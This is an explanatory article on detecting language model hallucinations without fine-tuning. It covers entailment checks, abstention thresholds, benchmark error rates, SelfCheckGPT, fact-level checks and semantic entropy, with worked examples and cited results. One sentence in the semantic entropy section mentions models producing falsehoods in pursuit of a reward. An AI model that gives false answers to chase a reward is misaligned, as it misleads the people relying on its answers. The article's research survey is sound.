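# Reducing language model hallucinations without fine-tuning, and why heuristic methods certify nothing

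## What is a hallucination, and what can be done about it without retraining?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing and then adjust them to answer questions. The answers are fluent whether or not they are true. A hallucination is a false answer stated fluently and confidently, such as one citing a court case that never took place.

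Developers can try to reduce hallucinations by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further. This changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training-free methods leave the weights alone and act on the prompt, how the model picks words, or the finished answer. Many generate several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree. Most training-free methods are heuristics, meaning they have done well in tests, but nobody has proved a limit on how many wrong answers they let through.

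### How a model produces an answer

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the user or the provider sets. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer ends.

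Suppose a model is asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and its answer so far is "It opened in". For simplicity, suppose only three years can come next, with probabilities at temperature T = 1 of 0.5 for 1932, 0.3 for 1931 and 0.2 for 1930. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it returns 1932. Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so ten sampled answers would contain about five 1932s, three 1931s and two 1930s. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely (at T = 0.5, the probability of 1932 rises to about 0.66), and as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

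The greedy answer here happens to be right, but it looks the same as the answer of a model that gave 1932 a probability of 0.99. The model's uncertainty shows only in the probabilities, or in how its answers vary when someone asks the question ten times, and sampling methods use this variation.

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, but the resulting answer is not always the model's most likely answer, though people often describe it that way. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If the most likely first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, the pair has probability 0.30. A first token with probability 0.4 followed by one with probability 0.9 gives 0.36, but greedy decoding never reaches that pair because it has already chosen the other first token.

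Random token selection is one of several causes of hallucination. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) lists token selection and decoding among the causes that arise when a model runs, alongside causes in the data and training. Turning off the randomness therefore does little to prevent hallucinations. If the most likely token is wrong, greedy decoding, which always picks that token, gives the wrong answer every time.

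### Which errors count

Researchers define "hallucination" differently. Lamba and colleagues apply the word to any content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as incorrect information delivered without appropriate qualification. Under this definition, a wrong answer phrased as "possibly 1931, but I am not sure" is an error but not a hallucination.

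The narrower definition, which covers only confident or plausible errors, better captures the danger, since a hedge at least prompts the reader to check. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it this way. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should keep hallucination apart from expressed uncertainty, and 4 reported having done so in their own work. When Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 methods, the detectors flagged openly uncertain replies more often than confident errors, so a detector can score well largely by flagging replies that already tell the reader they may be wrong.

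When a model is confidently wrong, it sometimes has no stable answer, and repeated sampling gives 1928, then 1934, then 1931. At other times it gives the same wrong year in every sample, so comparing samples doesn't reveal the error.

Errors about a supplied document need to be treated separately from errors about the world. For example, a model summarising a contract may give the notice period as 60 days when it is 30. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) separates faithfulness (whether the supplied source supports the text) from factuality (whether the text agrees with the world). A summary may be factual but unfaithful because it adds a true fact that the document does not contain, or faithful but not factual because it repeats the document's own mistake. Many papers call the added fact a hallucination even though it is true, so a detector's score on document summaries may be a poor guide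 to its performance on factual questions.

Kim and colleagues instead classify errors by whether the model can answer correctly when the question is rephrased. They put each question to a model in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five decoding settings. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion"; if none does and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a "confabulation". About ten paraphrases were enough for stable labels. The labels still depend on how many variants are tried, since an extra paraphrase can change a confabulation to a semantic illusion but not the reverse. Fixes that take little compute worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

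This split does not correspond exactly to whether a model's samples agree. A model with no relevant information may give a different wrong year each time, and Kim and colleagues would still call the error a confabulation. Other researchers use "confabulation" specifically for such arbitrary, shifting answers, so the word's meaning depends on the paper.

### Entailment

Matching the wording of two answers is a poor way to check whether they mean the same thing. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a Llama model repeated its exact wording across conditions only 34% of the time, but the labels of its answers agreed 85% of the time.

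The usual tool is entailment. One text entails another when the second must be true if the first is. For example, "The bridge opened in March 1932" entails "The bridge opened in the 1930s" and contradicts "The bridge opened in 1935". Its relation to "The bridge cost more than planned" is neutral, because the opening date does not determine the cost. An entailment model, also called an NLI (natural language inference) model, is a classifier that assigns one of these three labels to a pair of texts, usually with a probability for each label. Belikova and Rykov use parallel categories for checking claims against evidence, which may support a claim, contradict it or leave it undetermined.

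Entailment depends on direction. If the first pair is reversed, the label changes to neutral, because a bridge that opened in the 1930s need not have opened in March 1932. Two answers have the same meaning only if each entails the other. If the entailment holds in only one direction, one answer is vaguer than the other. Direction also matters when checking a summary against its source. Suppose a trial report states that a drug reduced pain in adults, and a summary states that it reduced pain in adults and children. The summary entails the report, but the report does not entail the summary. A check that tested only whether the summary entails the report would approve the summary, even though the claim about children was invented.

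Entailment is also a relation between texts, and it doesn't depend on whether either is true. "It opened in 1935" and "1935 was the year it opened" entail each other even though both are false. The entailment model itself makes mistakes, and these affect any score that relies on it.

### Abstention, thresholds and AUROC

Once a method has given each answer a suspicion score, the simplest way to decide which answers to show is to set a threshold. The system shows an answer if its score is below the threshold and otherwise abstains, which means it replies "I don't know" instead.

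Suppose a model gives five answers. Three are right, with suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with scores of 0.4 and 0.9. With no threshold, the user sees all five, and 40% are wrong. Withholding answers that score above a threshold of 0.5 leaves three, one of them wrong. The acceptance rate, the share of questions answered, is 60%, and the error rate among answered questions is 33%. A threshold of 0.35 leaves two answers, both right, and an acceptance rate of 40%. Both thresholds also withhold the right answer that scored 0.6.

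AUROC measures the ranking without using a threshold. It is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a random right one. The five answers make six wrong–right pairs, and the wrong answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not give the error rate among the answers a user sees, which also depends on the threshold and on how many answers were wrong to begin with.

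A confidence score can be calibrated, meaning that it matches the model's accuracy on average, and still be useless for deciding when to abstain. Yona and colleagues give the example of a method that assigns 60% confidence to every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time. Because every answer gets the same score, the scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Abstention requires this ability, called discrimination, and the published results on it are middling. Yona and colleagues found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions.

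They also simulated how many right answers this would discard. With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers, so a user who asked 100 questions would lose 39 of the 75 right answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. A different distribution of scores would change these figures, but it is hard to reduce errors without losing right answers unless the ranking is close to perfect.

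### Why avoid fine-tuning, and what access the alternatives need

Fine-tuning can also reduce hallucinations, for instance by penalising non-factual outputs, but it is expensive for a large model. It also needs labelled examples, such as questions with checked answers, and in medicine or law that means paying specialists. Much of the work starts again when a new model replaces the old one. Customers of most leading commercial models have no access to the weights, so they can fine-tune only if the company offers it, and on its terms.

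The main advantage of training-free methods is that the user doesn't have to own or alter the model. However, sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times the computation of sampling one, and choosing a sensible threshold still requires some questions with known answers.

Which methods a user can apply depends on how much of the model they can see. With text alone, the user can ask the same question repeatedly and compare the answers, or ask the model to check its own work. These methods can be used with almost any commercial model, as long as repeated answers can vary. Some providers also return token probabilities, which let the user directly calculate how likely the model was to produce a given answer. Only the developer and people running a model whose weights they can download have access to its internal states, the numbers the network computes to produce each token.

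Customers of closed models cannot see internal states, which matters most for errors that persist through every rephrasing. In their re-test on two models, Kim and colleagues found that internal states were more informative than outputs about these errors, while comparing meanings worked best for errors that rephrasing can fix.

### How often the leading models are wrong

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall in law, health, software engineering and other fields. Scores run from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. On version 1.1, launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. A year earlier, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial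 Analysis, 2025). The progress is real, because the questions became harder when version 1.1 dropped those that most models could answer.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It is easy to misread as the share of all questions answered wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate at 4%, and Carbon has 11%. The share of all questions answered wrong can be calculated from the net score, c − w, where c is the share answered right and w is the share answered wrong. For Carbon, c − w = 0.54 and w = 0.11 × (1 − c), so it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but with a net score of 46 it must be wrong on about 22% of questions. Its hallucination rate by the benchmark's definition would be near 70%. Argon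 is wrong on at most 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for an older pair of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. These results show the same trade-off more starkly.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined (or partly right) | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 36% | 7% |
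| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA (2025) | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini, SimpleQA (2025) | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

The last column and the first two rows are calculated from the published figures. In the last column, partly right answers on AA-Omniscience count as declined. The two tests use different questions, so only models on the same test can be compared.

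o4-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The research paper *Why language models hallucinate* attributes much of the problem to grading by accuracy alone. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0. Training models to score well on such tests therefore favours guessing. If each wrong answer instead loses one point, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half.

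A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer many questions. On an earlier snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It had declined or only partly answered almost every question it didn't get right.

Abstention also depends heavily on the prompt. The *SimpleQA Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group, reports results on a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. When Epoch AI added an instruction that wrong answers carry no penalty and that a guess is more useful than "I don't know", the average refusal rate across the re-tested models fell from 15% to under 1%.

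Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. OpenAI warns that error rates on such conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. Similar caution applies to the benchmarks, because their makers deliberately chose hard questions.

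### Lowering a rate and proving a limit

Suppose a consistency check cuts the error rate among answered questions from 25% to 10% on a test set. This measurement is useful, but it doesn't show how high the rate could be on next month's questions, or how much of the improvement was due to luck in the choice of test questions. A certificate is a proof that the error rate stays below a chosen figure, such as 5%, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. A method can greatly reduce the measured error rate without providing such a proof.

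## How can a model's other answers be used to check a sentence?

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) compared a model's repeated answers to check a long answer sentence by sentence. The method needs no reference texts, token probabilities or labelled examples, and researchers still use it as a baseline for new detectors.

This check assumes that facts learned in training recur across a model's sampled answers, while invented ones vary. When the training data mentions a fact often, the model tends to give the right words a high probability, so most samples contain the fact. When the data contains little on a subject, many continuations have similar probabilities and the samples differ. Manakul and colleagues give the example of "Lionel Messi is a", where "footballer" is a very likely next word, and "John Smith is a", where almost any profession could follow. If a model writes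 that John Smith is a carpenter, its other samples will probably give him other jobs.

Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, tested a closely related premise on GPT-3, a long-superseded OpenAI model. They compared GPT-3's normal answer with a second one that had to begin with words such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Right answers stayed the same 83–90% of the time and wrong ones 33–48%, depending on the opening words and the set of questions. The gap is large, but many wrong answers stayed the same too. On one set, where GPT-3 answered only 346 of 1,000 questions correctly, about 286 right answers and 215 wrong ones stayed the same with "It must be", so about 43% of the stable answers were wrong.

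### Scoring a sentence with an entailment model

SelfCheckGPT has five variants, which differ in how they compare a sentence with the samples. The entailment variant works as follows:

1. Generate the main answer at temperature 0 and split it into sentences.
2. Generate 20 more answers to the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. Give the entailment model one whole sampled answer as the premise (the text it should assume is true) and one sentence from the main answer as the hypothesis (the text to judge). The model produces a raw score for each of its three labels.
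4. Drop the neutral score and convert the other two into a contradiction probability.
5. Do the same with the other 19 samples and average the results.

The formula in step 4 is

P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

where z_c is the raw score for contradiction and z_e the raw score for entailment. The final average lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a more suspect sentence.

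Suppose the main answer contains the sentence "She was born in Leeds", and a user draws ten more samples. Six also mention Leeds, and each gives a contradiction probability of 0.05. The other four name other towns, and each gives 0.95. The sentence's score is the average, (6 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.95) / 10 = 0.41.

The score of 0.41 measures how strongly the samples contradict the sentence, as judged by the entailment model. It is not a 41% chance that the sentence is false, because it would be the same wherever she was born. To act on the score, the user has to pick a threshold, and the method gives no rule for picking one.

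Dropping the neutral label lets a sample with no information about her birthplace change the score a lot. Suppose the entailment model gives such a sample raw scores of 4 for neutral, −1 for entailment and −1 for contradiction. The contradiction probability is below 1% with all three labels but 0.5 without the neutral one. If the raw contradiction score rises from −1 to 0, the two-label probability becomes 0.73.

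### The other four variants

The BERTScore variant uses a standard measure of sentence similarity, computed from numerical representations of the words. It finds the sentence in each sample most similar to the one being checked, averages these similarities, and subtracts the average from 1. The question-answering variant generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence. A second program answers them from the main answer and then from each sample, and the score rises with the number of mismatches.

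The n-gram variant, which requires the least compute, counts words or short runs of words across all the answers. Its best version uses only the rarest word in the sentence, on the theory that a name or date that hardly appears elsewhere is probably invented.

In the prompting variant, a language model reads each sample and answers whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average of these values. Each sentence takes one model call per sample. Manakul and colleagues estimated that the 1,908 sentences in their test cost about $20 to check with the model then behind ChatGPT and $200 with GPT-3, at 2023 prices.

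### The test on GPT-3 biographies

No suitable test set existed, so Manakul and colleagues made one. They picked 238 people and other subjects with long entries in WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies, and had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about each. Annotators then labelled all 1,908 sentences, judging 40% to be entirely hallucinated, 33% to contain some false information and 27% to be accurate. Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences, and their agreement on which were accurate was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). When they disagreed, the researchers used the worse label.

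The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. When a detector looks for false sentences, precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of all false sentences that it flags. Flagging more sentences raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area summarises precision across all levels of recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | False sentences | Entirely false sentences, harder test | True sentences |
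|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities (average) | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 46.0 | 44.2 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 40.1 | 48.1 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 41.0 | 58.5 |
| Entailment | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 |
| Prompting | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 |

The harder test excludes the 32 passages that GPT-3 made up entirely, and the detector must find the completely false sentences in the rest. This is closer to what a user needs, because a mostly correct answer with a few fabrications is harder to check than one that is wrong throughout. The entailment variant does much worse on this test, scoring slightly below BERTScore.

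Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This barely changed the entailment variant's figure for finding false sentences (91.2 instead of 92.5), but raised its figure for true sentences from 66.1 to 71.6. The prompting variant's figure on the harder test rose from 53.2 to 65.3, so one paragraph of reliable text was better than 20 samples at picking out specific errors.

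### Why the first figure looks so good

A detector that assigns scores at random has a precision equal to the base rate, the share of sentences that are false. In the GPT-3 biographies, about 73% of the sentences it flagged would be false. The entailment variant's score of 92.5 is therefore a gain of 19.5 points out of a possible 27. For detecting true sentences, chance is 27 and the gain is 39 points out of a possible 73. The method clearly beats chance on both tasks, but the 92.5 is so high largely because most of the sentences were false.

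If a detector flags 80% of false sentences and 20% of true ones, the share of its flags that are correct depends on how many sentences are false. That share is 92% when 73% of sentences are false, 53% when 22% are false, and 17% when 5% are false. The detector and its AUROC are the same in all three cases.

*FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested SelfCheckGPT on a second set with a lower base rate of hallucination. The set contains 460 answers by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to a range of factual requests, and 21.7% of the sentences contain a hallucination. The entailment variant scored 32.6 for finding these sentences and the prompting variant scored 46.9, while chance would score 21.7. The entailment variant scored 85.6 for finding true sentences, but chance alone would score 78.3.

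The drop probably has other causes besides the base rate. The answers in the second set include many lists, which may not suit the method. Also, the version of GPT-3.5 that wrote some of the answers was no longer available, so Sawczyn and colleagues drew the samples from a later version. Disagreement between two versions of a model doesn't necessarily indicate uncertainty in the first.

### Checking facts instead of sentences

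When a sentence is partly wrong, a score for the whole sentence doesn't show which part to fix. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. Only the last year is wrong; it should be 2022.

In *FactSelfCheck*, a language model breaks the main answer into three-part facts, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). One variant extracts facts from each sampled answer in the same way and counts how many samples lack a given fact. Another asks a language model whether each sample supports the fact. A sentence can then take the score of its most suspect fact, which worked better than averaging the scores of all its facts.

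On the GPT-3 biographies, FactSelfCheck did not improve the scoring of whole sentences (92.5, against 93.6 for a re-run of SelfCheckGPT's prompting variant). It did better on single facts, with 93.4 against 86.2, where chance was 66. This comparison favours FactSelfCheck, because SelfCheckGPT does not score facts and Sawczyn and colleagues had to derive fact scores from its sentence scores. Both methods caught about 95% of the false facts. FactSelfCheck did better because it wrongly flagged fewer true facts, though it still flagged 47% of them, compared with 68% for SelfCheckGPT.

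They then gave GPT-4o the flagged items and asked it to correct the biographies from memory. Without any flags, 23% of the corrected sentences were factual. A list of suspect sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of suspect facts raised it to 31%. These are relative gains of 10.6% and 35.5%, but 64% of the sentences were still false with the list of suspect facts. They chose the flagging thresholds using the same biographies, so the gains might be smaller on new text.

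Checking each fact takes more model calls than checking each sentence. A typical biography in this set has eight sentences and about 23 facts. With 20 samples, SelfCheckGPT's prompting variant takes 160 model calls per biography, and the FactSelfCheck variant that checks facts directly against the samples takes about 470.

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared methods of this kind on five newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models wrote biographies and passages about subjects such as mountains and chemical elements. For single claims, the best AUROC on each combination of model and subject set ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. For whole sentences, it never exceeded 0.72. Checking each claim against the samples with an entailment model gave the best AUROC or came within 0.01 of it, although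 some of the other methods were far more elaborate.

In their results, averaging the plain entailment probability, with the neutral label kept in, beat SelfCheckGPT's formula in all ten combinations. Keeping the neutral label means that a sample that omits a claim counts against that claim. Such omissions seem to be useful evidence, perhaps because models often leave out details they are unsure of.

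Filtering by these scores can make an answer much more accurate. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, this removed about 23 wrong ones and 27 correct ones. Most of the scores were at best moderately calibrated, so they should not be read as probabilities.

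Another approach is to turn each fact into a question and ask the model again. Gupta and colleagues do this for names, numbers and similar details, and use a second model to compare the new answer with the original. On three sets of questions and two small models, their method beat SelfCheckGPT's prompting variant in three of the six cases, tied in one and lost in two, and it needs far fewer calls. Bouchard and colleagues had less success with questions about single claims, where AUROC stayed between 0.56 and 0.65. In one of their examples, the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor becomes the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" This has several right answers, including comedian and writer, so the model can give different answers without making a mistake. The approach probably works best when a question has only one right answer.

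Fact-level methods also have to determine whether two samples contain the same claim. *DECK* (2026), which classifies hallucinations by consistency and confidence, lists this as an open problem for long texts because the wording and order of the content vary between samples.

### Results on newer models

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions, with five samples per question. The table gives the AUROC of SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant on three of the models they tested, all much smaller than the leading commercial models.

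| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Science reasoning | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The results depend heavily on the task and the model. The method is close to useless on science reasoning. Entailment models learn mostly from short everyday sentences, so long derivations may be too hard for them to compare. The BERTScore variant did better on this task, scoring 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B.

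Sampling has also lost some of its advantage over token probabilities. In the 2023 test, the entailment variant clearly beat GPT-3's own probabilities. On question answering in *OpenHalDet*, a score based only on the token probabilities of a single answer did slightly better than the entailment variant on all three models (0.76, 0.67 and 0.67). Where a provider returns these probabilities, using them takes almost no extra computation.

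Results from small tests can be misleading. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four very small models on three sets of 50 questions and measured agreement by the overlap between the claims in five samples. The AUROC was 0.64 overall and 0.93 on one set, but the models had given only five wrong answers on that set, so one or two different answers could have changed the 0.93 considerably.

Sampling now takes less computation than it did in 2023. Manakul and colleagues had already found that most of the benefit came from the first few of their 20 samples, and Bouchard and colleagues saw negligible gains beyond five. *Decoding Memories* (2025) describes a way to generate samples up to three times faster by skipping redundant computation, without making detection worse.

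A harder problem is that strong models can be consistent but inaccurate. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) used SelfCheckGPT to rate the models themselves, giving higher marks to those whose samples agreed. Leading models such as GPT-5 scored high on this test but lower on tests of factual accuracy, including SimpleQA. Samples from such models vary little, so a consistency check has few disagreements to use as signs of error.

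## How can disagreement in meaning be measured?

SelfCheckGPT scores the sentences of a long answer one at a time. For a short answer to a single question, a more direct check is to measure how widely the samples vary in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced a measure of this variation called semantic entropy. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2024.

### Why entropy over wordings misleads

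Entropy describes how evenly probability is spread over a set of outcomes. If the outcomes have probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

Entropy calculated over a language model's exact wordings can overstate disagreement in meaning, because it counts different phrasings of the same answer as separate outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats. Now suppose the three answers are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", with the same probabilities. The entropy over wordings is still 0.94 nats, although the model now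 puts 90% of its probability on one city. Combining the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

Length also distorts the figure. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a long answer usually has a lower probability than a short one with the same meaning. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. This correction has little theoretical justification and does not account for paraphrases.

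### From ten answers to one number

Semantic entropy takes five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times at a temperature above zero.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare each later answer with one member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then divide by the total so that the groups' probabilities sum to 1.
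5. Compute the entropy of these group probabilities.

The entailment model receives the question along with each answer, because a short answer such as "Paris" entails nothing on its own. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris".

If the provider returns token probabilities, the formulas for steps 4 and 5 are

P(C_i) = Σ_{s in C_i} p(s) / Σ_{all s} p(s)

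SE = −Σ_i P(C_i) log P(C_i)

where C_i is the i-th group and p(s) is the probability of the sampled answer s, usually corrected for length. If only the text is available, the share of samples in each group replaces its probability:

P(C_i) = n_i / M

where n_i is the number of answers in the group and M is the number of samples.

Suppose six of ten answers about the Sydney Harbour Bridge give 1932, three give 1931 and one gives 1930. The counting version yields −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats. Ten answers with the same year yield 0, and ten with different years yield ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. Like SelfCheckGPT's score, the result doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, so ten answers of 1931 would also yield 0.

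### How well it finds wrong answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested the idea on OPT, an older open model from Meta, with ten samples per question. On TriviaQA questions, the samples contained 3.9 different meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for counting the meanings.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran the larger test, reported in the *Nature* paper *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 400 test questions. The researchers left out the reference passages that come with some of these questions because the models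 made too few mistakes with them.

For each question, the model gave one answer at a temperature of 0.1, and GPT-4 marked it right or wrong against a reference answer. The model then gave ten more answers at a temperature of 1, and GPT-3.5 grouped them by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues measured how well the entropy across these groups predicted GPT-4's mark for the first answer.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
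|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, with examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

The counting version did about as well as the one that uses token probabilities. AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, which is clearly better than the alternatives but still within the middling range that Yona and colleagues reported.

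Farquhar and colleagues try to detect only confabulations in the narrower sense, wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. They do not try to detect errors that a model repeats because its training data was wrong, falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward, or systematic failures of reasoning. They state that the method "does not guarantee factuality". The excluded share can be large. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that for 39% to 99% of hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, all the samples fell into one group, so the entropy was zero.

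Longer answers must first be split into claims, because two paragraphs can agree on some claims and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer and answered each question three times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over the six questions, with the original claim counted among the answers. This score ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true. Poorly aimed questions caused most of the method's mistakes, which fits the weak results Bouchard and colleagues later had with questions about single claims.

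### Cost

OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from the authors' research group at Oxford, estimates that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer. It recommends about five samples. Generating them takes most of the computation, since the entailment model can be much smaller than the model it checks. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but the grouping procedure rarely needs to compare them all, and nine comparisons are enough if every answer agrees.

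Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduced the number of samples needed by also using the probability the model gave each one. Suppose the first sample is "1932" and the model gave that exact text a probability of 0.85. The meaning "1932" must then have a probability of at least 0.85, so the entropy is probably low, and further samples would add little. Their method starts from an estimate, based on 200 training questions, of how many different meanings the answers to a question usually have. It updates its estimate of the entropy after each sample and stops once the estimate is precise enough, so difficult questions get more samples than easy ones.

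On average, it needed 59% as many samples as the *Nature* method to reach the same AUROC. The advantage is largest when samples are scarce. With a small Llama 3.2 model on TriviaQA, two samples per question gave an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.70 for the counting version. With five samples, the AUROCs were 0.79 and 0.78.

### Meanings that the samples miss

A few samples may not include every meaning the model could express. The counting version gives the missing meanings zero probability, so its entropy is too low on average. The underestimate can be large when there are many possible outputs. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), a model wrote formal specifications for 161 programming tasks. The average entropy rose from 1.44 bits with five samples to 2.84 with 30 and 3.17 with 50, and it was still rising. Short factual answers usually vary less than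 specifications.

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. If many species turn up only once, there are probably others that nobody has seen yet. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, applied a standard ecological formula to sampled answers:

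estimated number of meanings = k × n / (n − f)

Here n is the number of samples, k the number of groups and f the number of groups with only one answer. For the 6, 3 and 1 split, this gives 3 × 10 / 9 = 3.33 meanings instead of 3. McCabe and colleagues combine this figure with a second estimate based on the entailment scores. They then reduce each group's share to leave room for unseen meanings, and they give rare groups extra weight. In the example, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06 nats.

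They tested the correction on five models and four sets of questions, using semantic entropy computed from 100 samples as the true value. With ten samples, the corrected estimate was closer to that value in all 20 cases. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8. The correction also improved the ranking of wrong answers, which a more accurate entropy estimate does not guarantee.

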